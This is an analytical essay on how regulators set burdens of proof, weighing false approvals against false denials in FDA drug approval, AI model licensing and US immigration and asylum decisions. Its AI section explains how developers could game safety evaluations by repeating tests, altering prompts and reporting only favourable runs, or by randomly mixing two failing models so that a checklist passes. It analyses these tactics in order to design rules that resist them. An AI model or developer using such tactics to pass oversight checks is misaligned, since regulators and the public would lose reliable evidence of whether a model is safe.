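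Britain provides a partial check, since British companies worked with the same science and faced the same scare. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Assuming the ratio would otherwise have stayed the same, American introductions in the later period were 46% of what they would have been, compared with 34% in Peltzman's model for the same years. The British comparison therefore implies a smaller but still large effect.

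The FDA also objected that Peltzman counted all new drugs when only important ones mattered, and that the number of important ones had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the criteria for importance were subjective and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant shift. A third objection was that sales are a poor measure of medical value if doctors prescribe badly. This is a weakness in his method, but it is an odd defense of the law, because the remedy for doctors misusing good drugs is to regulate prescribing.

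The 1973 paper did not consider safety. Peltzman addressed it in a longer study, which Seidman describes as highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented.

### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the medicines that patients could get in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971, without using economic models. He found that the United States lagged considerably. He then reviewed the medical evidence on most of the missing drugs and concluded that doctors should generally have had them. When he surveyed doctors in both countries, British doctors considered the drugs important, but American doctors mostly hadn't heard of them.

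The FDA had told the Senate that Americans were missing no valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this was nearly true by definition, since the FDA treated a drug as known to be safe and effective only when the evidence was good enough for approval. In 1974, the director of the FDA's drug bureau appeared beside Wardell at a hearing and retracted the agency's earlier statements.

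Two of the missing drugs were the beta-blockers practolol and oxprenolol, heart medicines that some patients with asthma could take when they could not tolerate the American alternative. Practolol had been a leading example of a false denial, but it became an example of a false approval when it turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen in some patients. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

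The lag also reflects more than the legal standard. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff blamed one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already. FDA managers then removed some of the bottlenecks. Wardell said in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly, although the 1962 law had not changed.

### Drugs that went wrong after approval

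Evidence on false approvals comes from tracking drugs after they go on sale. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and FDA safety alerts. About a third of the products (71) had at least one such event, and the first typically came about four years after approval.

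There were only three withdrawals, though this finding is often cited as if a third of approvals had been mistakes. A new warning usually means that doctors should use the drug more carefully, and most of these drugs were probably still worth approving. Rare harms are also hard to find before a drug is sold. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has an 82% chance of missing it.

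Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck, shows how much damage a drug can do when its harms are missed. The FDA approved it in 1999. A large trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, but Merck argued that the difference arose because the older drug protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after a trial against placebo showed a higher risk of heart attack and stroke. An analysis led by the FDA scientist David Graham estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

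Most of that harm followed the warning signs of 2000, so the approval in 1999 was only part of the failure. Experts also disagreed about whether the drug should be off the market. In 2005, an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 in favor of letting Vioxx return, because some patients got relief from it that they couldn't get elsewhere, but Merck never brought it back.

Deadlines may increase the risk of such errors. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to decide most applications by a set date. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals clustered just before these dates, and that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. They first estimated that these drugs had 5.5 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, with a confidence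 interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff challenged the data, and the journal published a correction.

Downing and his colleagues found a similar pattern in later drugs, with about 1.9 times as many safety events among those approved near the deadline. But difficult applications take longer to review, so more of them would be approved near the deadline even if nobody rushed. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer safety events than the rest, which suggests that speed by itself is not the problem.

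### Counting both errors together

Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, compared the gains and losses from the faster, fee-funded reviews. They estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper bound on the harm was about 56,000 life-years, which counts all those lost to drugs that companies submitted under the fee system and later withdrew for safety reasons.

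This comparison measures gains and losses differently. The gains are economic benefits to patients and companies, converted to years of life at $100,000 per year, so they depend on what people and insurers paid for drugs. The losses are health effects, and they leave out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. However, they also include harm from some withdrawn drugs that a slower FDA would have approved too, which overstates the harm caused by faster approval.

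The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the FDA could read the same files faster. That reduces one kind of false denial without lowering the standard of proof. The study is therefore good evidence for hiring reviewers but provides little evidence about whether the FDA should have accepted weaker proof.

*Peltzman Revisited* also concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Delay does exceptional harm in a pandemic, so this case is weaker evidence about the average drug. We also know now that these vaccines worked, which regulators had to judge at the time.

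### Why the errors are not equally visible

Patients injured by an approved drug can be identified and often have lawyers, while deaths for lack of a refused drug are recorded as deaths from the disease. This difference is the main argument that regulators are too strict, and FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt made it in the 1970s. He said that in the previous ten years Congress had held so many hearings criticizing drug approvals that the FDA had not tried to count them, but that the agency could not find one in its history about a failure to approve a drug.

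At the 1973 hearings, for example, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly told Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, but also explained that much of the loss came from drugs that companies had never developed, which nobody can name. Nelson told him that his case collapsed without a name.

Seidman suggests that this pressure led to many more advisory committees at the FDA, as well as the excess caution that Viscusi and Zeckhauser criticize. One official admitted that the agency wanted to spread the responsibility more widely.

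In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, argues that the FDA's power rests on its reputation with many audiences, including doctors, scientists, companies, patients and Congress. A bad approval damages that reputation in a way the agency can't easily undo, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence. But a reputation for heartless delay also hurts the agency, and the strength of each threat depends on which audiences are paying attention.

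Patients with a known disease who are waiting for a known drug can be very visible. In 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. In an earlier study of approval times, Carpenter found that the FDA decided faster on drugs for diseases with wealthier patient organizations and more press coverage. Companies also press for faster approval, and they deal with the agency constantly. When Senator Edward Kennedy asked the consumer advocate Ralph Nader whether industry and consumer groups put equal pressure on the FDA, Nader answered that industry's was a thousand times greater.

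The claim that regulators are too strict is most convincing for drugs with no organized patients behind them, especially drugs that don't exist yet. For promising drugs against well-publicized fatal diseases, pressure on regulators may well lead to too many approvals. We can't infer from the unequal visibility of the two errors which way the FDA errs on average.

### One pivotal trial or two

The FDA's recent changes concern pivotal trials, the large final trials meant to prove that a drug works. In 1997, Congress confirmed that one pivotal trial could be enough if the company also had "confirmatory evidence", such as data on how the drug acts in the body or results from a related disease. Single trials then became common. About 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the last five years reached the market on one study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug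 approvals* (2026).

In February 2026, two of the FDA's leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the agency would expect one trial plus confirmatory evidence by default. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biologics. They conceded that a second trial cuts the chance of passing an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, because the substance would have to succeed by chance in both trials. But they argued that companies no longer test inert substances, since they now know much more about how a drug works before the final trials. A pivotal trial costs an estimated $30–150 million and may take years.

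They did not mention that a working drug also has to succeed in both trials. If each trial has 80% power, only 64% of working drugs pass both. The table applies these figures to 1,000 drugs entering final trials, first with a pessimistic prior and then with the 77% prior implied by the previous section's assumptions about mid-stage trials.

| Share of drugs that work | False approvals: one trial | Two trials | False denials: one trial | Two trials | Cost ratio above which the second trial is worthwhile |
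|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 0.6 | 20 | 36 | 0.7 |
| 77% | 6 | 0.1 | 154 | 277 | 22 |

In the first row, the second trial is worthwhile even if a false approval is slightly less harmful than a false denial, but in the second row it is worthwhile only if a false approval is at least 22 times as harmful. Prasad and Makary in effect claim that modern drugs belong in the second row. That may be right for a cancer drug aimed at a known mutation and wrong for a new antidepressant. They gave no estimate of the prior, but said the FDA might still require more trials when a drug's mechanism is vague or when the trial measures a short-term or indirect outcome.

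The table leaves out confirmatory evidence and the time and money a second trial takes, all of which favor a single trial. It also leaves out the second trial's additional patients, who give the FDA another chance to notice side effects.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center for more than 20 years, supported the change. She expected it to affect mainly drugs for common diseases, since the agency already approved cancer and rare-disease drugs based on one trial. A missed side effect can affect the most people when a drug treats a common disease. In the United States, millions of patients took Vioxx for ordinary pain.

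It soon became unclear whether the announcement was binding. Prasad left the FDA at the end of April and Makary in May. In June, the agency published a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which is not legally binding. The draft explains how companies across disease areas can rely on one rigorous trial with confirmatory evidence. It treats this as a routine option but, as Mondaq notes, does not make it the default. It also drops an earlier discussion of one trial as the equivalent of two, so a company with a single trial always needs confirmatory evidence.

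For serious diseases that lack good treatments, the FDA's reasoning is similar to the error-cost rule. The agency accepts somewhat more uncertainty about a drug's effectiveness because it weighs that uncertainty against the risk of rejecting or delaying a drug that works.

In July, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas disowned two earlier articles by Makary and Prasad, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*. One had proposed a looser approval route for treatments of rare genetic diseases, but the other had asked for randomized trials of certain cell therapies, so Makary and Prasad had not been loosening standards everywhere. Diamantas did not specifically address the one-trial article, but he pointed to the FDA's guidance database for its policies.

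In November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency had quietly shelved Makary's program of very fast reviews. Diamantas then resigned, effective December 4, and the government named Sara Brenner the next acting commissioner, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). A company that designs a trial today may submit the results years from now to officials who have not committed to how many trials they will require.

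### Outcomes that nobody records

All of these studies lack data on how Americans would have fared on drugs the FDA refused, because Americans mostly don't take those drugs. Millions of patients may take a drug once the FDA approves it, and some of its failures then come to light. Wardell looked at Britain instead, but that works only for drugs that another country approved. Peltzman had to infer the rest from a model.

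The record of failures is also incomplete. Doctors can easily mistake a drug-induced heart attack for an ordinary one, as they presumably did with many Vioxx patients. An agency that monitors drugs more closely will find more problems, so it could look more careless than one that hardly monitors at all.

The FDA could not decide where to set its standard now from an estimate of the 1962 law's total effect, even a perfect one. The law could have done more harm than good while some parts of it, such as the control of human testing, were worth keeping. To choose between requiring one trial and two, the FDA needs to know what the second trial adds for each drug. Companies also consider the standard when they choose which drugs to take into expensive trials, so changing the standard changes which drugs the FDA judges.

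## How the standard changes what is submitted

The worked example assumed that 100 of the 1,000 applications were unacceptable, whatever cut-off the authority chose. In practice, if passing gets easier, applicants have more reason to submit weaker products, so the share of unacceptable products among the applications also rises.

### When a useless drug is worth testing

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that does not. A trial costs $10 million. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing, and a working one an 80% chance.

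| Value of approval to the company | Expected gain from testing a useless drug | Expected gain from testing a working drug |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | −$5 million | +$70 million |
| $1 billion | +$40 million | +$790 million |

Suppose the trial and the pass mark stay the same but the value of approval changes. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses money on average by testing it, so it does not apply, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company applies. With 20 useless drugs for each working one, an average of one useless drug passes for every 0.8 working ones, so 56% of approved drugs are useless.

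Let α be the chance that a useless product passes, R the profit from approval before the cost of testing, and C that cost. A company that knows its product is useless still gains by applying when αR is greater than C. To keep it out, the regulator needs:

**α ≤ C/R**

This allows a pass rate of 10% when approval is worth $100 million but only 1% when it is worth $1 billion.

This condition does not depend on the prior or on the harm a bad product would do, so it is a separate requirement from the L/(L + B) rule and can conflict with it. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated an optimal significance level of 27.9% for a pancreatic cancer drug. At that level, a $50 million trial is profitable on average for any useless drug that would earn more than about $180 million if approved. Bates and colleagues object that the 2019 version of the study ignores how looser thresholds would affect the supply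 of unpromising drugs. The study's 50% prior that a drug works would also fall as more useless drugs were submitted.

### Firms that know more than the regulator

Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) presents what they believed was the first formal model of regulatory error in which the agency's caseload depends on what applicants expect it to do. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows a product's true quality, but the firm starts with a better estimate. The firm can run up to two experiments and can submit or abandon the product at any stage. Each experiment either succeeds or fails, and the regulator also sees the result. Experiments and submissions both cost money. The regulator wants higher quality than the firm needs to make a profit, so it requires one success from a product with a good initial estimate and two from a product with a poor one.

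Firms with the best private information and early results tend to submit soonest. The regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products, but it can rarely tell products just below its standard from those just above it.

How a firm's size affects approval errors depends on how long its research lasted. Experiments are expensive for small firms, so those with weak products are tempted to skip them and submit early. The regulator therefore distrusts short research from small firms and refuses more of it. A small firm that has kept paying for experiments is more believable, and the regulator may accept all such submissions, including some bad ones. False approvals are therefore more common among large firms after short research and among small firms after long research. False denials follow the opposite pattern. A higher cost of submission similarly increases false approvals, because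 it makes each submission more credible and the regulator approves more readily.

Carpenter and Ting compared these predictions with FDA decisions on new drugs over about 25 years. They found that larger firms had fewer false approvals, by two measures, under particular conditions, as the model implies for long research. The data are observational and test only the predictions about false approvals. The model is also too simplified to give the FDA a numerical threshold.

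### A significance level based on money

The economist Aleksey Tetenov used the deterrence condition to explain why regulators use significance tests. Tetenov pointed out that such tests are hard to derive from ordinary decision theory, which normally balances the two errors instead of putting a fixed limit on one of them.

Tetenov's explanation needs three assumptions, listed in *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information* (2012): proposers of an innovation benefit from approval even if it does harm, know more about its quality than the regulator, and must pay for the data in advance. A limit on false approvals then limits how much someone with a bad product can expect to gain by seeking approval. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows that a regulator can screen out every proposer whose product looks undesirable from the start by committing to a test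 at the level C/R, the cost of the data divided by the proposer's gain from approval. Tetenov estimates this level at about 15% for an average final-stage drug trial, much looser than the usual 2.5%.

An average of 15% means approval is worth about 6.7 times the cost of the trial. A 15% test would therefore encourage companies to submit useless drugs in any market where approval is worth more than that, and those markets have the most sales and often the most patients.

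It also matters that the agency commits to its standard. Suppose deterrence works perfectly, so that all applicants have working drugs. A test with 80% power still refuses a fifth of them. Anyone who reviewed the agency's files would find many false denials and no useless drugs that the test had caught. The agency would be tempted to approve everything. If it did, companies would notice and start submitting useless drugs again.

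Prasad and Makary argued that companies no longer test inert substances. Better science may well be most of the reason, but they may have overlooked that the two-trial standard also made testing an inert substance a very poor investment.

### Who decides when to stop testing

In these examples, the company runs one trial of a fixed size. In *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani study research that produces evidence gradually. A company pays for the research and wants approval, while an evaluator wants to approve only good products. Henry and Ottaviani compare arrangements that give the two sides different powers to commit in advance, and judge each arrangement by the two sides' combined payoff.

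The company and the evaluator each have a reason to stop research at the wrong time. Once the evidence is just good enough for approval, the company gains nothing from another experiment that might weaken it. An evaluator who does not pay for the research has little reason to stop asking for more. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that giving authority to the company is better when research is expensive enough. That conclusion depends on the combined payoff of the company and the evaluator covering everyone affected. If a bad product also hurts people whose losses neither considers, the case for letting the company decide is weaker.

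### What a placebo would earn at the FDA

Bates and colleagues applied the deterrence condition to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules. They assumed the final trials cost $50 million in total and calculated the expected gain from testing a placebo. The last column follows from their figures.

| Rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected gain if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | Value at which a placebo breaks even |
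|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both successful | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million | $80 billion |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million | $10 billion |
| Two trials, at least one successful | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion | $1 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, although the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The default Prasad and Makary announced, one trial at the ordinary 2.5% significance level, falls between the bottom two rows. Under that default, a placebo would break even at $2 billion, or higher if the confirmatory evidence the FDA also requires is hard to fake.

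These figures depend heavily on the assumed trial cost of $50 million. Bates and colleagues chose a low cost because a company with a useless drug would want a small, cheap trial, which is also more likely to give a fluke result. Other estimates of the average cost of final-stage trials are $255 million and $291 million, which would raise every break-even value more than fivefold. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, and insurers' refusal to pay for a doubtful drug. So the table shows which rules would rely on those other protections, but it does not show that companies are testing placebos.

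The other big simplification is the assumption that the company knows its drug is useless. Companies seldom know this, and the rule deters them less when they are unsure. When the trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million, as before, a company that knows its drug is useless won't run the trial. A company that gives its drug a 1 in 15 chance of working has a 10% chance of passing, so it breaks even. If the drug has any better chance of working, the trial is worth running. If every applicant were at the break-even point, 47% of the approved drugs would be useless.

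The share of approvals that go to useless drugs still has an upper limit. A company that applies to make money must have at least a C/R chance of passing. Useless drugs contribute at most α to that chance, so the limit is αR/C, as long as companies judge their chances correctly. In this example the limit is 50%, and cutting α to 1% would lower it to 10%. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, prove a tighter limit and extend it to companies that dislike risk. Their approach partly avoids the problem of a company choosing its own prior, because the regulator can infer something about what the company believes from its decision to pay for a trial, without having to trust its claims about the drug.

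### Linking permitted profit to evidence

A single significance level cannot suit drugs with very different markets. Bates and colleagues propose that the regulator limit a company's profit according to the strength of its evidence. A company could choose from any number of tests and profit limits, as long as the average profit allowed for a useless drug did not exceed the cost of the trial.

For a $10 million trial, the company might choose a 10% test with a $100 million profit limit or a 1% test with a $1 billion limit. Either way, a useless drug earns $10 million on average, which only covers the trial. A company with a working drug does best by choosing the level C/R, where C is the cost of the trial and R is what the drug could earn in its market, so the regulator does not need to know R. Dividing the permitted profit by C gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most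 1 if the product is useless. Bates and colleagues prove that menus of this kind, and no others, give the best worst-case result to a regulator that knows nothing about how many products are useless.

The scheme also loosens the standard when little money is at stake. In the example, if a drug can earn only five times the cost of its trial, the significance level rises from the usual 5% to 20%. Assuming the drug has a small effect, its chance of passing rises from 26% to 56%.

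The FDA does not cap prices or profits, so it could not adopt this scheme under its present rules. A cap also makes more sense for a useless product than for a dangerous one, which can do great harm while earning very little.

### Good products that never apply

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives more attention to false denials. In its model, product quality varies continuously instead of being either good or bad. The company knows its product's quality, but the regulator knows only how quality varies across products. The company chooses how many patients to test and pays a fixed cost plus an amount per patient. If its product is worse than what is already on the market, its best choice is the smallest trial allowed, as Bates and colleagues also assumed.

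For any significance level, applying is worthwhile for a developer only if the product meets a minimum quality. A looser level lowers that minimum. At one critical level, the minimum equals the quality of existing products, so developers submit all the better products and none of the worse ones. A stricter level prevents no further false approvals, because developers already withhold the worse products, and it deters them from submitting some good ones. The best level is therefore never stricter than the critical one. It may be looser if the regulator is willing to accept some false approvals to reduce false denials.

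Hossain and colleagues also show that the agency can draw the wrong conclusion from its own files. When the standard loosens, applicants start to submit products that are only slightly better than existing ones, and the agency often refuses them. It can therefore refuse a larger share of the good products submitted even as the total number of good products lost falls.

Estimates from published costs and revenues for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines put the critical level at about 5% for a drug with typical revenue in each category, which matches the conventional threshold. For a cancer drug that earns $5 billion, the estimate was between 10% and 20%, so the conventional threshold may discourage effective drugs with smaller markets.

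The match with 5% only weakly supports the model. The data don't show which drugs the FDA approved or which ones worked. The result comes mostly from dividing a typical fixed cost of $648 million for a cancer drug by a lifetime revenue of $10–15 billion, and both numbers are rough. The fixed cost also includes research and development, and a company may have spent most of that before it learns that a drug is weak. If only a $50 million trial remains, the critical level for a $13 billion drug is about 0.4%. Whether the conventional threshold is too strict or too loose therefore depends on when companies learn that a drug is weak.

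A hypothetical example shows how good candidates are never submitted. Suppose an old, cheap medicine works against a rare disease and approval would be worth $25 million. Each trial costs $10 million and has 80% power.

- With one trial, the company expects $20 million for a cost of $10 million, so it applies.
- With two trials, its chance of passing both is 64%. It expects $16 million for a cost of $20 million, so it never applies.

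Patients lose a working drug, but the agency has no refusal on record. Subsidizing the trials is an alternative to loosening the standard. If a public fund paid $5 million towards the two trials, the company would expect to gain $1 million. A company would still expect to lose money testing a useless drug at this price, because the drug's chance of passing two 5% tests is 1 in 400. A subsidy is riskier for a product with a huge market, where the cost of testing is what deters companies from submitting useless products.

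Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, makes a more general version of this argument in *Burden of Proof* (2012). He argues that we should choose the burden of proof by its effects on how people behave before any case begins. Lawyers usually think of it as a question about the case in front of them, such as whether the defendant more likely than not did wrong. If punishment requires less evidence, fewer people will do harmful things, but some will also give up harmless or useful activities that a court could mistake for harmful ones. The best threshold balances these effects and need not match any particular probability of guilt among the people who end up in court. It also depends on the size of penalties and the effort put into enforcement, because these affect behavior too.

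Kaplow was mainly concerned with punishment for past acts. In an approval system, the useful activity that the rule discourages is testing good products, such as the medicine for the rare disease. His approach addresses the right question but is hard to apply because nobody can name the products that companies gave up on, as Peltzman had to explain to the Senate.

### Stopping when the results look good

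A company that can check its results during a trial has more chances to pass. If it applies a test with a 2.5% false-positive rate after each of five equal batches of patients and stops at the first success, a useless drug has about a 7% chance of passing. Drug regulators therefore require companies to state their stopping rules in advance.

In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) look for contracts that remain safe even if the company stops testing whenever it likes. They use a running evidence score that, for a useless product, averages at most 1 whenever the company stops. Such a product therefore has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching a score of 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100.

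The regulator can use this to grant rewards in stages. Suppose the company pays $10 million to enter. The regulator could let it earn $50 million once its score reaches 10 and another $500 million at 100. A company with a useless product would earn at most $5 million on average from each milestone, so it could not expect to profit. A company with a good product can start earning before it has finished testing, which reduces false denials caused by waiting.

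Chugg and colleagues assume that the company pays once, at the start, however many rounds of testing follow. The earlier multi-stage version by Bates and colleagues allows a cost per round but requires a fixed maximum number of rounds. The newer paper's guarantee stops useless products from being profitable but does not ensure that companies with good products will want to take part.

### AI developers with cheap tests

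An AI developer has already paid for training by the time it tests a finished model for dangerous capabilities. Automated tests can cost very little compared with the revenue from release. Suppose one test run costs $100,000, release is worth $1 billion, and a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing. The developer's expected gain from testing such a model is then almost $50 million. To deter the developer through the cost of testing alone, the authority would have to reduce that chance to 0.01%.

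The developer may also be able to repeat a failed test. If the runs were independent, 20 runs would give a 64% chance of at least one pass for at most $2 million, and 90 runs would give a 99% chance for at most $9 million. Repeated runs of the same test on the same model are not really independent, since a model that reliably shows a capability will usually show it again. But the developer can change the prompts, the tools, the model version or the choice of tests, and report only the most reassuring result.

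In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus explain when a regulator needs to correct for the testing of multiple hypotheses. If the cost of research rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses tested, no correction is necessary, because the researcher pays for each additional chance of success. If the cost stays the same regardless of the number, the regulator should make each test stricter. AI tests are often close to this second case. In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, Michaillat and McCloskey propose a similar remedy for academic research, with thresholds strict enough to allow for researchers who keep looking until they find a significant result.

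To make either correction, an authority needs to know roughly how many attempts there were. It could make developers register tests before running them and report all the results, or it could run the tests itself. It could also penalize failure. In the example, a penalty of about $53 million would deter a developer that gets only one run, but it wouldn't apply to failed runs that a developer doesn't report.

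The drug models apply imperfectly to AI because they are about products that don't work. An AI model that an authority should refuse may be dangerous because it works extremely well. Hossain and colleagues argue that a useless drug is unlikely to become a blockbuster, since doctors and later studies would discover that it doesn't work. But customers have no such reason to stop buying a useful AI model if the harm falls on other people. The developer may also believe that its model is safe, and the standard deters only applicants who expect to fail.

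Higher testing costs would help deter developers from submitting unsafe models but could drive away small developers. With a 5% pass rate, a flat fee just above $50 million would deter a developer from submitting an unsafe model worth $1 billion, but would also shut out a perfectly safe model worth $30 million. A fee slightly above 5% of the profit at stake would avoid this, because a safe model with an 80% chance of passing would be worth submitting however small the profit. The developer would have to pay even if its model failed, since a fee due only on approval would not deter it. It would also have a reason to understate its expected profit, which is another reason to limit what it may earn.

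*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of licence to AI. The regulator can see only a model's outputs. A provider pays a fee for a licence whose value depends on the test results. The aim is for providers to take part if and only if they meet the requirement.

They prove that this is possible only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant (and a technical condition holds). Many reasonable requirements fail this test. Suppose a rule allows an error rate of at most 10% for each of two groups of users. Model A has error rates of 2% and 16%, and model B has 16% and 2%, so both break the rule. A provider that sends each request to A or B at random has an error rate of 9% for each group and passes. Checklists are vulnerable in general, because two models that fail different items may pass every item when mixed.

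The regulator can reject all such mixtures, but then it also rejects honest providers with similar results. Or it can replace the checklist with a weighted average. A limit of 8% on the average error across the two groups would exclude A, B and the mixture, which all average 9%. However, a model with error rates of 0% and 15% would pass, which is what the original rule was meant to prevent.

Whether the mixture evades the rule depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to keep each group's average error low, the mixture achieves that. The mixture is more worrying if the rule is meant to keep a bad model out of use, because each model in the mixture still handles half of the requests.

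Singh and colleagues tested a licence on two image classifiers that told land birds from water birds. One relied heavily on the photo's background, which the regulator wanted to discourage, and the other was trained to rely on it less. With a fee of 15 and a limit of 250, the better model's licence grew to the limit, while the other never recovered its fee. This shows that the method can work on a small task where the regulator already knows what a bad model's results look like. The regulator might not know this for a new and dangerous capability. The method also assumes that providers care only about expected profit, so it might not stop a provider that would accept a loss to release before a rival.

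## What immigration and asylum decisions show about burdens and errors

A company that doubts its evidence can run another trial or decide not to apply, but people who ask to enter or stay in a country often can't do either. Immigration law is also useful for comparison because it has several burdens of proof, and the same person can face all of them with the same government.

### Four burdens for one person

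Cardoza-Fonseca, a Nicaraguan woman, came to the United States as a visitor in 1979 and stayed longer than she was allowed. When the government began deportation proceedings, she asked for protection. Her brother, a political activist, had been tortured and imprisoned in Nicaragua, and she feared that the authorities would interrogate and torture her too. A case like hers can involve four kinds of decision.

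| Decision | If nobody proves anything | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa | No visa | The applicant: that they qualify as a visitor, to the officer's satisfaction |
| Deportation | The person stays | The government: the facts that make the person deportable, by clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence |
| Asylum | No asylum | The applicant: a well-founded fear of persecution |
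| Withholding of deportation | No protection from return | The applicant: that persecution is more likely than not |

The visa rule is the strictest towards the applicant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entitlement to nonimmigrant status*, in a copy checked in February 2026, requires officers to presume that most applicants for temporary visas intend to settle until the applicants satisfy them otherwise. The rule exempts some skilled workers and employees whom a company transfers to the United States. The statute quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Basis for Refusal Under INA Section 214(b)* (2012) requires visitors to satisfy a second officer when they arrive. It sets no standard of proof beyond the officer's satisfaction. American courts rarely review visa refusals.

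This burden is easiest to defend for ordinary tourists. They know their own plans better than the officer does, they can usually produce evidence of a job or a family at home, and most of those wrongly refused lose only a trip. A person who needs the visa to escape danger loses much more, but that loss is irrelevant under the visa rule. Letting Cardoza-Fonseca in looks like a false approval under that rule, because she did not leave, but it may have saved her from torture if her fear was well founded.

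Once a person is in the country, the burden shifts to the government. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Woodby v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1966) concerned two residents whom the government wanted to deport. One of them, Sherman, had arrived from Poland in 1920, aged 14. The government claimed that he had gone to fight in the Spanish Civil War under another name and re-entered the country without inspection in 1938. Its witness was recalling events from 27 years earlier and admitted he might have identified the wrong man. The officials who ordered the deportation never made clear how sure they had to be.

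Sherman wanted the criminal standard, and the government wanted "more likely than not". The Court chose a standard between them. It required clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence because deportation could force a resident to give up every tie formed in the country, and because the Court already required that standard to take away citizenship, which often causes less immediate hardship than deportation. The two dissenters did not dispute the hardship but argued that Congress had already set a lower standard and that the Court had no right to raise it.

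The Court's reasoning concerned people with long-established lives in the country, but its rule covered every deportation case, including those of recent arrivals. Congress narrowed this protection in 1996. Now, once the government shows that a person is a foreigner, anyone whom officials never formally admitted must prove lawful presence. Two people with similar jobs and families can therefore face opposite burdens of proof because officials formally admitted one of them decades ago and not the other.

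In *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that asylum doesn't require proof that persecution is more likely than not. Cardoza-Fonseca had conceded that she was in the country illegally, but she sought asylum and withholding of deportation (now called withholding of removal), which forbids the government to return someone to a country where they are in danger. The immigration judge had applied the more-likely-than-not standard to both. The Court quoted an example from the legal scholar Atle Grahl-Madsen, in which a government kills every tenth man or sends him to a labor camp. Anyone who escaped from such a country would plainly have a well-founded fear of going back.

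The Court used 10% only to show that a fear can be well founded when persecution is unlikely, and left the exact meaning of "well-founded fear" to later cases. People often cite the case as setting a 10% threshold, but it did not set one.

### Why the thresholds do not simply follow the costs

If an official grants protection whenever the chance of persecution exceeds 10%, the L/(L + B) rule implies that refusing someone who will be persecuted is nine times as bad as protecting someone who won't be. A threshold of 50% implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. Congress is unlikely to have held both views about the same people.

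In *Cardoza-Fonseca*, the government made the related objection that it seemed odd for asylum to be easier to get than withholding, since asylum gives a person more. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that passing the asylum test only makes a person eligible, and the Attorney General may still refuse. A person who passes the stricter test for withholding has a right not to be sent back. In one earlier case, the immigration appeals board found a man eligible for both and gave him only withholding.

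So the low threshold for asylum comes with a second filter, official discretion, that the high threshold for withholding lacks. This explains how the two rules fit together, but it leaves a gap. An official can use that discretion to refuse asylum to someone who faces a 30% risk of torture, and that person has no right to withholding. Anyone who compared two regimes by their standards of proof alone would miss this, because the regime with the generous standard may refuse more people at the next step.

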